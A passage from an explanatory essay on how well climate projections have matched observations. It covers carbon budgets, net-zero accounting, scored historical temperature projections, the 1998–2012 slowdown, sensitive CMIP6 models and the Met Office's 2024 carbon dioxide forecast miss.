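# Climate prediction error, permafrost and methane feedbacks, and the limits of emissions-target forecasts

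## Projections, error ranges, carbon budgets and emissions targets

A climate projection is an estimate of how global temperature, and with it ice, sea level and rainfall, would change if greenhouse gas emissions followed an assumed path. Research groups produce projections with computer models and attach an error range to each. Governments use them when setting emissions targets, the best known of which is net zero by 2050. At net zero, removals of greenhouse gases from the atmosphere balance remaining human emissions. Supporters often present the target as the way to keep warming below 2 °C.

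Confidence in that claim should depend partly on the record of earlier projections, since some outcomes have fallen outside the stated ranges. It should also depend on natural processes that add to warming once it has begun. Of these, thawing permafrost causes the most concern. Permafrost is ground that stays frozen for at least two years in a row. When it thaws, microbes break down the old plant matter in it and release carbon dioxide and methane.

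### From emissions to warming

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, an annual update of the main climate figures, that the world emitted 56.8 ± 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (GtCO2e) in 2024. This unit converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect over a century. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry accounted for 38.6 billion tonnes of the total, methane for 9.3, and carbon dioxide from forest clearing and other land use for 4.6. Nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases made up the rest.

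Oceans and plants absorb part of the emitted carbon dioxide, and the rest accumulates in the air. In 2025 its concentration reached 425.6 parts per million, about 50 percent above the preindustrial level. The methane concentration was 1,936 parts per billion.

Higher greenhouse gas concentrations cause radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance measured in watts per square metre. The gases let sunlight in and hold back part of the heat that would otherwise escape to space. Forster and colleagues put the human contribution since 1750 at 3.10 watts per square metre, with a range of 2.35 to 3.83. Most of that uncertainty comes from aerosols, the fine particles from burning coal, ship fuel and forests, which reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Aerosols offset about 0.96 of the greenhouse gases' 3.58 watts per square metre, with a range of 0.40 to 1.58.

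Forcing warms the planet with a delay. The planet gains more energy than it loses until its surface is warm enough to radiate the surplus away, and the ocean takes up about 91% of the extra heat in the meantime. The energy surplus averaged 0.40 watts per square metre over 1976–1995 and 1.04 over 2006–2025.

Finally, warming alters natural carbon stores, which in turn affects greenhouse gas concentrations. Forster and colleagues cite an estimate that wetlands released 6 to 7 million tonnes more methane a year in the 2010s than in the previous decade, mostly because of higher temperatures. The increase equals 0.16 to 0.20 GtCO2e a year, or about 0.3% of human emissions. The University of Exeter (2025), presenting that year's global carbon accounts, reported that climate change and deforestation together had turned the forests of Southeast Asia and much of tropical South America from carbon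 dioxide sinks into sources.

The distinction between a cause of warming and a response to it is partly a convention. Forster and colleagues count all wildfire smoke as forcing, although a hotter climate makes some fires worse. This choice noticeably affects total forcing, which rose by 0.13 watts per square metre between 2024 and 2025. A drop in smoke accounted for 0.11 of that rise.

Scientists regularly use five terms to quantify this chain. The definitions below follow the 2021 glossary (*Annex VII*) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

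The transient climate response is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. The deep ocean is still warming at that point, so the transient response is lower than the warming that would eventually occur if the concentration stayed doubled.

A feedback is an effect of warming that itself increases or reduces warming. Melting sea ice, for example, increases warming because the dark water it exposes absorbs more sunlight than the ice did.

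An Earth system model simulates the carbon cycle along with the atmosphere and ocean, so it can calculate how much of the carbon dioxide emitted stays in the air. It needs so much computing time that research groups can run it for only a limited number of emission paths.

An emulator is a small, fast model fitted to reproduce the results of large ones. It can run thousands of emission paths, but it will lack any process missing from the large models unless its builders add that process.

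El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific east of the date line that returns roughly every two to seven years. Its cold counterpart is La Niña. El Niño temporarily raises the global average temperature without any change in human emissions, so one hot year is weak evidence about the long-term trend.

### Projections and forecasts

The same glossary distinguishes a climate projection from a climate prediction or forecast. A forecast is an attempt to estimate what will happen. A projection depends on a scenario, an assumed future path of emissions or concentrations, and the IPCC notes that the assumptions behind it "may or may not be realized".

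In everyday usage, forecasts are often called projections. The Global Carbon Project, a research consortium, "projected" a 1.1% rise in fossil emissions for 2025 in *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025*, published that November. The figure did not depend on an assumed emissions path, so it was a forecast, and the year's accounts could prove it wrong. It was at the top of the range that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) later estimated, 0.4% to 1.1%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the programme's annual emissions report.

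That UNEP report also gives temperature projections. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, and countries' commitments to 2.6 °C. The two figures are compatible because each assumes a different path, a condition omitted by a headline that puts the world "on track" for one of them. If governments cut emissions much faster and the world warmed by only 2 °C, neither projection would have failed. A projection fails as climate science only when emissions and other forcings stay close to the assumed path but the temperature differs from what was projected.

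### Stated ranges and coverage

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% range for each day's rainfall, such as 2 to 9 millimetres. One day with 12 millimetres does not discredit the forecaster, because a 90% range should miss one time in ten. The proper test is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges. Over a hundred days, about ninety outcomes should fall inside. If only seventy do, the ranges are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident. If all hundred do, the ranges are probably wider than necessary.

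A short record is a weak test of whether a forecaster's error ranges are well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issues ten independent 90% ranges still has a 65% chance of at least one miss and a 7% chance of three or more. The problem is severe for climate projections because a projection for 2100 yields only one outcome. Successive years or decades are also not independent, so thirty years of temperatures amount to far fewer than thirty tests.

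In IPCC usage, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. Forster and colleagues estimate human-caused warming with three statistical methods and report the smallest range that encloses the 90% ranges from all three. Like the IPCC, they label this combined range only "likely", which allows for errors that the three methods share.

### Carbon budgets and net zero

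Warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount people have emitted, so a tonne emitted in 1960 contributes about as much to today's temperature as a tonne emitted in 2020. The warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide is called the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE).

Any temperature limit therefore implies a limit on total emissions. The remaining carbon budget is the carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming reaches the chosen limit, at a stated probability and after an allowance for other gases and aerosols. For an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, Forster and colleagues put it at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, a little more than three years of emissions at the 2025 rate. Their probabilities cover only the uncertainty in TCRE. They leave out the zero emissions commitment, which is the warming or cooling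 still to come after carbon dioxide emissions stop, and how far countries will cut methane and other pollutants. Depending on those cuts, the budget could be around 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, a change greater than the whole amount left for 1.5 °C.

A finite budget also explains why targets are set as net zero. As long as net emissions of carbon dioxide stay above zero, the total grows and so does the warming it causes. But the total also depends on how quickly emissions fall before the target date. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*, an online summary of the same indicators, warming would halt at around 1.7 °C if emissions fell by 1.6 billion tonnes every year from now on, reaching net zero by 2050. Starting from about 42 billion tonnes a year, that steady decline would emit roughly 525 billion tonnes by 2050. If emissions instead stayed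 flat until 2040 and then fell in a straight line to zero in 2050, the total would be roughly 840 billion tonnes.

### The Paris Agreement and the position in 2025

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Every five years each country must submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC), its own plan for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. The agreement does not specify how large the cuts must be. The United States left in January 2026, and UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the departure would add about 0.1 °C to projected warming.

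Forster and colleagues point out that the Paris Agreement does not define how to measure the warming it limits. Researchers usually use the 1850–1900 average as the pre-industrial level and interpret the 1.5 °C limit as warming sustained over decades, so 2024's warming of 1.51 °C does not by itself show that the limit has been breached. Forster and colleagues estimate that 2024 was 0.15 °C above the human-caused level, and El Niño and an unusually warm North Atlantic contributed to the excess.

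Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C, and is rising by 0.27 °C per decade (0.2 to 0.4). Measured warming that year was almost the same, at 1.39 °C. Record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker cooling from aerosols explain the pace. At that rate, human-caused warming would rise the remaining 0.13 °C to 1.5 °C in just under five years, around 2030.

These estimates change as data and methods improve. When Forster and colleagues recalculated human-caused warming for 2017, their estimate was about 0.1 °C higher than the one the IPCC published in 2018. That difference equals nearly four years of warming at the present rate.

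### Will emissions fall, and would that hold the temperature?

The statement that net zero by 2050 keeps warming below 2 °C combines two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that emissions will reach net zero by 2050, which depends on laws, prices, investment and politics. The second is that reaching it would keep warming below 2 °C, which depends on how strongly the climate and natural carbon stores respond.

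According to the 2026 UNEP report, emissions in 2035 would be 11–15% below their 2025 level even if countries carried out their current pledges in full. The path with the smallest achievable overshoot of 1.5 °C, meaning a temporary rise above the limit and a later return, needs a cut of 45%. Emissions are still rising, but their average growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016.

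Future warming would remain uncertain even if governments kept every promise. According to the science magazine Eos, UNEP's 2025 report found that full delivery of the pledges, including net-zero promises, would leave a 21% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Another UNEP study in September 2026 put peak warming at 1.8 °C on an optimistic reading of the pledges, according to the Climate Centre's *UN urges faster action to set world on course* (2026). That is 0.2 °C below the 2 °C limit, but the likely range for warming that has already happened is three times as wide as that margin.

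Permafrost emissions mainly affect temperature projections and have little effect on whether countries meet their emissions targets, because national inventories leave most of them out. These inventories, the emissions records on which countries base their NDCs, cover gases from human activity. For land, they cover only "managed land", where people have intervened for production or for ecological or social purposes, so they exclude gas from thawing, unmanaged tundra. A government could report net zero on time while the frozen ground in its territory released more carbon every year, and each tonne of that carbon dioxide would warm the planet as much as a tonne from a power station. Some permafrost does lie under land that countries class as managed, so the effect on the accounts is small but not nil.

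The same accounting boundary also affects what net zero means. Forests on managed land grow faster in air that is richer in carbon dioxide. Countries count this growth as a removal in their inventories, whereas scientists treat it as natural in the global estimates they use for carbon budgets. For 2023, the inventories add up to 45.7 GtCO2e, 10.6 GtCO2e below the main estimate of Forster and colleagues. If that gap persisted, the inventories could sum to zero while emissions by the scientific estimate were still about 10 GtCO2e a year.

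## Temperature projections since 1970 scored against observations

Climate scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970, and the older ones can now be compared with several decades of observations. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) scored 17 of them, using only the years after each was published. Modellers adjust the uncertain parts of a model with past temperatures in view, so those adjustments may partly explain a good match to earlier temperatures, but not a match to temperatures observed after publication.

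### Seventeen projections and two tests

Hausfather and colleagues searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave a series of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentrations it was based on. They found eleven papers with 14 projections, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports (1990, 1996 and 2001). They left the fourth report, from 2007, out of the main count because ten years of observations were too few to score it. They scored each projection through 2017, or through its last projected year if that came sooner.

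The temperature test compares the projected rate of warming with the observed rate, so a projection can fail it through a wrong emissions assumption alone. The forcing-adjusted test removes the effect of the emissions assumption by measuring how much warming came with each unit of radiative forcing. Hausfather and colleagues express the result as an implied transient climate response (TCR):

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

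Here ΔT and ΔF are the changes in temperature and human-caused forcing over the period, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. If forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre and temperature by 0.5 °C, the implied TCR is 1.85 °C. They calculated the observed value from five temperature records and 1,000 alternative estimates of actual forcing.

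They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of assuming no warming. A perfect projection scores 1, and one with a larger error than that assumption scores below 0. The score is roughly one minus the fractional error, so a projection with 30% too much or too little warming scores about 0.7.

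Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on the temperature test. Of the other seven, four had too much warming and three had too little. On the forcing-adjusted test, 14 of 17 were consistent. The table gives the median skill scores, with an asterisk for projections that were inconsistent with observations.

| Projection | Years scored | Temperature test | Forcing-adjusted test |
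|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41* |
| Benson 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19* | 0.42* |
| Sawyer 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nordhaus 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67* | 0.79 |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76* | 0.82 |
| Hansen and colleagues 1981, scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
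| Hansen and colleagues 1981, scenario 2a | 1981–2017 | 0.77* | 0.87 |
| Hansen and colleagues 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38* | 0.81 |
| Hansen and colleagues 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48* | 0.79 |
| Hansen and colleagues 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66* | 0.28* |
| IPCC 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe and Stouffer 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| IPCC 1996 | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
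| IPCC 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The average score was 0.69 on both tests, or a typical error of about 30%. Adjusting for forcing raised the number of passes from 10 to 14 but did not make the projections more accurate on average. Some of the extra passes must come from the wider uncertainty of the forcing-adjusted test, since actual forcing is known less precisely than temperature. The score for Manabe's 1970 projection dropped from 0.84 to 0.51, but it still passed, with an uncertainty range of −0.11 to 0.94.

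### Hansen's 1988 scenarios and the first IPCC projection

The best-known projection in the table, by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress in 1988. They ran one model with three scenarios. Scenario A assumed fast growth in emissions. Scenario B, which they thought perhaps the most plausible, assumed moderate growth. Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, with forcing roughly constant after 2000.

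Scenario B projected about 54% more warming between 1988 and 2017 than occurred. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the average estimate of actual forcing, mostly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. The excess forcing therefore explains about half of the error, and the model's response to forcing explains most of the rest. Scenario B passes the forcing-adjusted test because the 21% excess is within the uncertainty of the observations.

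Some of that 21% arises because models report air temperature everywhere, while the observed records combine air temperature over land with water temperature at the sea surface. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that a like-for-like comparison would lower model trends by about 7% (±5%), which would cut Scenario B's excess to around 13%.

The forcing-adjusted test shows a weakness when applied to the other scenarios. Scenario A's skill score implies about 62% too much warming, but its forcing grew 97% too fast, so the model's response looks about 18% too weak. In Scenario C the response looks about 72% too strong. All three runs used the same physics, so the differences must come from how the test treats the ocean's delay. Temperature lags behind when forcing rises quickly, which lowers the ratio of warming to forcing, and keeps catching up when forcing levels off, which raises it. A world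 cutting emissions towards net zero would look more like Scenario C than like the years from 1970 to 2017, so the test is least reliable in the situation that matters most for climate targets.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. rejected the favourable reading in comments on Gavin Schmidt's post *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), which presented the results of the study Schmidt had co-authored. Pielke agreed that nobody should fault Hansen for failing to predict emissions. But he argued that Scenarios A and B had carbon dioxide about right and that the other gases mattered much less, so it was fair to compare the projections directly with observed temperatures, and on that comparison they "ran hot". He also argued that the IPCC projections of 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007 were inconsistent with one another, so they could not all have been right.

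Pielke's first argument depends on the other gases being minor, and the 27% excess in Scenario B's forcing suggests that they were not. In his second, he overlooks that each IPCC projection assumed its own path of forcing, so the projections can differ without conflicting. He is right, though, that Scenario B projected too much warming, and its central estimate is too high even with the forcing corrected.

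The gap has since narrowed. According to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that climate scientists update every year, the world warmed by 0.23 °C per decade from 1984 to 2025. Scenarios A, B and C projected 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15 °C per decade, each with an uncertainty of 0.02 or 0.03. Scenario B's warming rate was thus about 26% too high. The earlier starting year and the record heat since 2023 each explain part of the drop from 54%.

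The IPCC's 1990 report attracted the same criticism. Its projected forcing rose 55% faster than actual forcing, an even larger error than in Scenario B. Its skill score of 0.63 implies roughly 37% too much warming. Because warming overshot by less than forcing did, the model's response per unit of forcing was about 12% too weak. The projection passed both tests. It passed the temperature test despite scoring lower than Nordhaus's 1977 projection, which failed, because its 27 years of data leave the trend more uncertain than Nordhaus's 40 years do.

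### Accurate projections from flawed models

Most of the 1970s projections matched later temperatures well, even though scientists at the time thought the world had been cooling for some decades. The projections came from energy balance models, which are simple calculations of the heat entering and leaving the planet, with little or no representation of winds and currents. Several were accurate partly because their errors cancelled out.

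Most 1970s modellers assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly to a change in greenhouse gases. Because the ocean absorbs heat for decades and delays the warming, their models warmed too much for each unit of forcing. The models also left out methane, aerosols and everything else except carbon dioxide, which kept their total forcing at the low end of the observed range. These two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right. Most of these papers also projected carbon dioxide to rise faster than it did, which raised their forcing.

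Mitchell's 1970 projection is the clearest case of errors cancelling out. It scored 0.91 on the temperature test, the second-best result in the table, but 0.41 on the forcing-adjusted test, which implies a response nearly 60% too strong. Sawyer's 1972 projection was accurate on both temperature and forcing, though Schmidt calls this accuracy "somewhat fortuitous".

Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection greatly underestimated the climate's sensitivity because it left out the adjustment of the stratosphere to added carbon dioxide and the absorption of sunlight by water vapour. Stephen Schneider identified the problem in 1975. His 1981 projection with Starley Thompson scored 0.76 on temperature, compared with 0.19 for the original.

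The comparisons show that the models' response per unit of forcing was about right, but they provide little evidence about processes that strengthen as the planet warms. Schmidt draws a broader conclusion, arguing that the success of both the simple models and the later ones, which simulate the circulation of the atmosphere, should increase confidence that current models are right for mostly the right reasons. But greenhouse gas forcing rose steadily for half a century and dominated natural variations, so almost any model with a response of about the right size could reproduce the trend. The forcing-adjusted test also starts from the gases already in the air, so it does not check how much emitted carbon dioxide stays there or how much carbon thawing permafrost adds.

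### Pass rates and coverage

The pass rates are 59% (10 of 17) and 82% (14 of 17). If the 17 results were independent and the 95% intervals were correct, about one projection should have failed. The probability of three or more failures, as in the 14-pass result, would be about 5%, which is borderline. The probability of seven or more, as in the 10-pass result, would be about one in 100,000, far too low to attribute to bad luck.

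The comparison with 95% is indirect, however, because the interval comes from the scoring method and reflects uncertainty about the observed and projected trends. The forecasters did not give it as a range for the future, so a failure does not show overconfidence the way missing a forecaster's own 90% range would.

The results are also far from independent. All 17 projections are scored against the same global temperature record over largely the same decades, so an unusually warm or cool spell shifts many scores at once. Five of the 17 come from two papers by Hansen's group. Scenarios A, B and C in the 1988 paper were alternatives, of which at most one could match actual emissions, yet all three count as failures on the temperature test. Keeping one scenario per paper, with Scenario B for 1988, leaves 14 projections. Nine or ten of them (64–71%) pass the temperature test, depending on which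 1981 scenario is kept, and twelve (86%) pass the forcing-adjusted test.

The second figure is more relevant to whether a given cut in emissions would hold the temperature. It suggests that modellers have usually got the climate's response roughly right, but that 95% confidence in a single projection would still be too high. The first figure matters for knowing what temperature to expect, because actual warming also depends on emissions.

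One reason for caution is that Schmidt, who helped score the projections, works at the institute that produced Hansen's. But the team published its data and code, so critics can rerun the analysis with other choices. Hausfather and colleagues also found no evidence that models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

### The slowdown of 1998–2012

Later projections come mostly from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same scenarios so that researchers can compare the results. The IPCC's 2007 report used the project's third phase, CMIP3, its 2013 report used CMIP5 (there was no CMIP4), and its 2021 report used CMIP6.

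Between 1998 and 2012 the Earth's surface warmed by only about 0.04 °C per decade, while the CMIP5 model runs warmed by an average of 0.21 °C per decade. In its 2013 report the IPCC noted that 111 of 114 runs had warmed faster than every version of the observed record it used. A 90% range drawn from those runs would have excluded the observed trend. By the end of 2017 researchers had published more than 200 peer-reviewed articles on the slowdown, which many called the "hiatus" or "pause".

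The count makes the models look worse than they were, for two reasons. First, the IPCC compared the runs with 100 versions of HadCRUT4, a temperature record from the UK Met Office and the University of East Anglia. Those versions differ only in how the global average was constructed, so only the spread of the models represented natural variability. Second, the period was not chosen at random, since it began with the strong El Niño of 1998 and drew attention because warming over it looked slow.

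According to *The slowdown in global mean surface temperature rise*, a briefing note from the Grantham Institute at Imperial College London, the IPCC attributed the slowdown about equally to natural exchanges of heat between ocean and atmosphere and to weaker forcing. Forcing weakened because the Sun had entered the declining phase of its cycle and a series of small volcanic eruptions had added reflective particles to the air.

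The IPCC had medium confidence that natural variability caused much of the gap between modelled and observed warming. Models produce their own El Niños and La Niñas, whose timing matches that of the real ones only by chance. The IPCC also thought that errors in the forcing data and, in some models, an excessive response to greenhouse gases might have contributed.

Later work also found errors in the observations. HadCRUT4 had gaps near the poles, where warming is fast, and its successor HadCRUT5 fills them. Buoys had gradually replaced ships as the source of sea temperatures, and the records did not yet correct for the difference between their readings. RealClimate estimated in 2021 that errors in CMIP5's assumed forcing had added roughly 0.1 °C to the projected temperature, and that comparing projected air temperatures with a record based partly on sea temperatures had added another 0.05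 °C.

Marotzke and Forster compared observed and simulated trends over every 15-year period from 1900 to 2012 to check whether the 1998–2012 gap between models and observations was unusual. They concluded that chance variability dominates such differences over 15 years, and found no sign that the models' differing sensitivity explained them. The IPCC's 2021 report redid the 1998–2012 comparison with HadCRUT5, using model output only from places with measurements. It also weighted each model equally, whereas the 2013 report had given more weight to models with more runs. From the new comparison, the IPCC identified a group of runs with less warming than the observed average and used them to map the typical pattern of a slowdown.

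The best evidence that the slowdown was temporary is that the world warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade from 2011 to 2025, ten times the 1998–2012 rate in HadCRUT4.

### The overly sensitive models of CMIP6

Some models in the next generation, CMIP6, are much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than any in earlier phases, and eventually warm by more than 5 °C when its concentration doubles. Transient climate responses in CMIP6 models range from 1.3 to 3 °C, whereas the IPCC's 2021 report gives a best estimate of 1.8 °C and a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C. Researchers call the models with the highest values "hot models".

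The simple average of CMIP6 models warms about 23–25% faster than the observed record since 1970, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* (2025), a repost of an article by Zeke Hausfather. It reaches 1.5 °C of warming around 2025, about five years earlier than CMIP3 and CMIP5 do.

The IPCC treated all models as equally good in its earlier reports but stopped doing so in its 2021 report. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, his annual review for Carbon Brief, describes the new approach as in effect weighting models by their performance, so that the projections agree with the range of climate sensitivity supported by several lines of evidence. Schmidt had called for something similar before the report appeared. In 2022, Hausfather and four colleagues proposed a simpler filter that keeps only models with a transient climate response between 1.4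 and 2.2 °C, the IPCC's "likely" range. The remaining models reproduce the IPCC's projections and project that warming will pass 1.5 °C around 2030.

Filtering models by climate sensitivity improves the projections but makes them harder to test against past temperatures. Researchers use past warming to decide which sensitivities are plausible, so a filtered ensemble matches past warming partly because of how its models were selected. Its agreement with the record since 1970 is therefore not independent evidence of its accuracy, and only the years from about 2021 onwards can test it properly.

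### Where recent temperatures fall

Hausfather's December 2025 comparison covers three CMIP generations and the filtered version of CMIP6. He compared observed trends with the models' 5th to 95th percentile range for every starting year between 1970 and 2011.

| Models | Average warming since 1970, compared with observations | Position of recent observed trends |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 (run about 2004) | About the same | Above the range for trends starting after 2002–2004 |
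| CMIP5 (run about 2011) | About 10% too fast | Above the range for trends over the past 18 years |
| CMIP6, all models | About 23–25% too fast | Slightly above the average |
| CMIP6, filtered | Similar to CMIP5 | Inside the range |

CMIP3 and CMIP5 match observed warming well over the past half century but show too little warming over the past two decades. The full CMIP6 set has the reverse pattern. The observed trend for 2011–2025 is further above the CMIP5 average than the 1998–2012 trend, as measured in 2012, was below it.

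The two misses were in opposite directions and fell within three decades. This suggests that the CMIP5 spread is too narrow for 15-year trends more than it suggests that the average response is too strong or too weak. The evidence is limited because both periods drew attention only after they had begun to look unusual. The later period also starts with a strong La Niña in 2011 and includes the El Niño year 2024, and both steepen its trend. Hausfather thinks natural variability quite likely contributed some of the 0.4 °C per decade.

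Comparisons for single years give similar results. Hausfather puts 2025 at 1.44 °C above the 1850–1900 average across eight datasets, almost exactly the average of all 37 CMIP6 models. The years 2023 to 2025 were warmer than the central estimate of the IPCC's 2021 weighted projection but generally stayed inside its range. They count as little more than one test of that range, because the same unusual heat affected all three.

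The models do worse above the surface. RealClimate reported in 2021 that satellite trends for the middle of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, were very much on the low side of the CMIP5 model projections, although surface trends were much closer to the model average. Researchers had not yet corrected those simulations for the errors in forcing. The satellite records also differ at lower altitudes, where one major record shows warming about as fast as at the surface and two others show considerably slower warming.

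Researchers still dispute whether the recent surface trend will continue. In 2024 Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues published *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*. In March 2026 Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reported a statistically significant acceleration after removing the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun. ICCI's summary of that study, *Significant Increase in Global Warming Rate Since 2015, Even with Natural Variability* (2026), gives a rate of about 0.35 °C per decade over the past decade, compared with just under 0.2 before. Forster and colleagues estimate a human-caused rate of 0.27 °C per decade, which would fit the filtered CMIP6 models better than the full set.

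### Were the hot models right?

Two studies from 2026 reach different answers from much the same data. Both use an emergent constraint, a method in which researchers plot each model's TCR against the warming it simulates for recent decades. Models that simulate more past warming tend to project more future warming, so the points lie near a line. Researchers then read off the TCR that matches the observed warming. In theory, the line's slope is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide divided by the forcing so far, the same ratio as in the formula for implied TCR.

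Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, applied the method to 31 CMIP6 models. They measured warming as the difference between the averages for 1975–1985 and 2014–2024, and estimated a TCR of 1.81 °C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. This estimate is only slightly higher than the one from data up to 2019, even though the newer data include the record years 2023 and 2024. The hottest models remained outside the range.

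Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, argue that earlier TCR estimates were about 0.3 °C too low because researchers had screened models against data for 1981–2014. Natural variability cooled the surface during that period, which includes the slowdown, and the data stopped before the recent warming. Gyuleva and colleagues estimated the cooling statistically and removed it. Their best estimate of TCR was 1.8 °C with data for 1981–2024, the same as the IPCC's, and 2.0 °C with data for 2001–2024 alone.

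Gyuleva and colleagues then added evidence that does not depend on surface temperature. Satellites have measured since 2001 how much sunlight the Earth absorbs and how much heat it radiates to space. Both rise faster in models with a high TCR. The difference between the two is similar in all models, perhaps because modellers adjust their models to match the observed value, so the team looked at each part separately. The observed trends pointed to a TCR of about 2.4 °C. Combining the evidence, they proposed a range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reports their best estimate as 2.25 °C, a quarter above the IPCC's.

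The weak point of this argument is the link between the satellite data and future warming. Only one family of models reproduced both the temperature trend and the satellite trends, even after Gyuleva and colleagues filtered out variability and used the same years for both. The line used to convert satellite measurements into a TCR therefore comes mostly from models that get the temperature trend, the satellite trends or both wrong. If the models share an error, for example in how clouds respond to warming, the line would give the wrong TCR. Gyuleva and colleagues acknowledge that a shared bias may explain part of the mismatch, and that they cannot rule out chance as the reason the most recent years give a higher TCR. Drew Shindell, a climate scientist at Duke University, told Aris that filtering out variability was valuable but that he was not yet convinced by the satellite trends as a measure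 of model quality.

The correction for natural variability is better supported, because the slowdown did end. But it raises the estimate for 1981–2024 by only about 0.1 °C, well within the range of Boardman and colleagues. The larger increase depends on the satellite data and the most recent years. The two ranges overlap between 1.9 and 2.33 °C, so both studies are compatible with a TCR somewhat above 1.8 °C, but only that of Gyuleva and colleagues is compatible with one near 2.6 °C.

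The difference matters for the 2 °C limit. Boardman and colleagues conclude that staying below 2 °C remains feasible, but they note that the high-sensitivity models exceed it even in SSP1-2.6, a scenario with relatively low emissions. If the true response is near the top of the higher range, countries could cut emissions as fast as that scenario assumes and still pass the limit.

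## Case studies: the heat of 2023, the CO2 rise of 2024, sea ice and sea level

Pass rates measure how often projections miss, but explaining the misses requires studying individual cases, four of which are well documented. The heat of 2023 and the carbon dioxide rise of 2024 exceeded single-year forecasts. Arctic sea ice and global sea level departed from projections covering several decades.

### The carbon dioxide forecast for 2024

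Since 2016 the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, has forecast each year's rise in carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian observatory with measurements going back to 1958. The rise is the difference between one calendar year's average concentration and the next. *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2024*, by Betts, Jones and colleagues, predicted a rise of 2.84 ± 0.54 parts per million (ppm). The range extends two standard deviations either side of the central estimate, so about 95% of outcomes should fall inside it. The actual rise was 3.58 ppm, the largest in the record and about 2.7 standard deviations above the central estimate.

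The forecast comes from a regression, a formula fitted to past years. In outline:

rise = a + b × E + c × N

E is human emissions of carbon dioxide, normally those of the previous year. N is how far the equatorial Pacific's surface temperature is from normal, averaged from April of the previous year to March of the forecast year. The constants a, b and c come from the historical record. The forecasters do the calculation around the turn of the year, so they combine measured Pacific temperatures with a seasonal forecast for the remaining months.

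The Pacific term stands in for the land sink, the net uptake of carbon by plants and soils. El Niño makes much of the tropics hotter and drier. Plants there grow less, while decay and fires release more carbon, so a larger share of human emissions stays in the air. La Niña has roughly the opposite effect. The forecasters also publish the formula's result for a neutral Pacific, which shows how much the term changes the forecast. For 2026, a Pacific 0.46 °C cooler than normal lowered the forecast from 2.56 to 2.37 ppm, or about 0.4 ppm per degree. For 2024, El Niño raised it from 2.34 to 2.84 ppm.

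The forecast had already allowed for a weak land sink, but the sink was even weaker than forecast. In an article for Carbon Brief, Betts, Jones and colleagues (2025, *Met Office*) explained that they had used the 2023 emissions figure of 11.1 petagrams of carbon (PgC). One PgC is a billion tonnes of carbon, equivalent to 3.67 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions in 2024 were about 11.3 PgC, and the extra 0.2 PgC would have added only 0.09 ppm. In *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2025*, they expected ocean uptake to have been slightly stronger than in 2023, so the ocean did not explain the miss either, which left the land.

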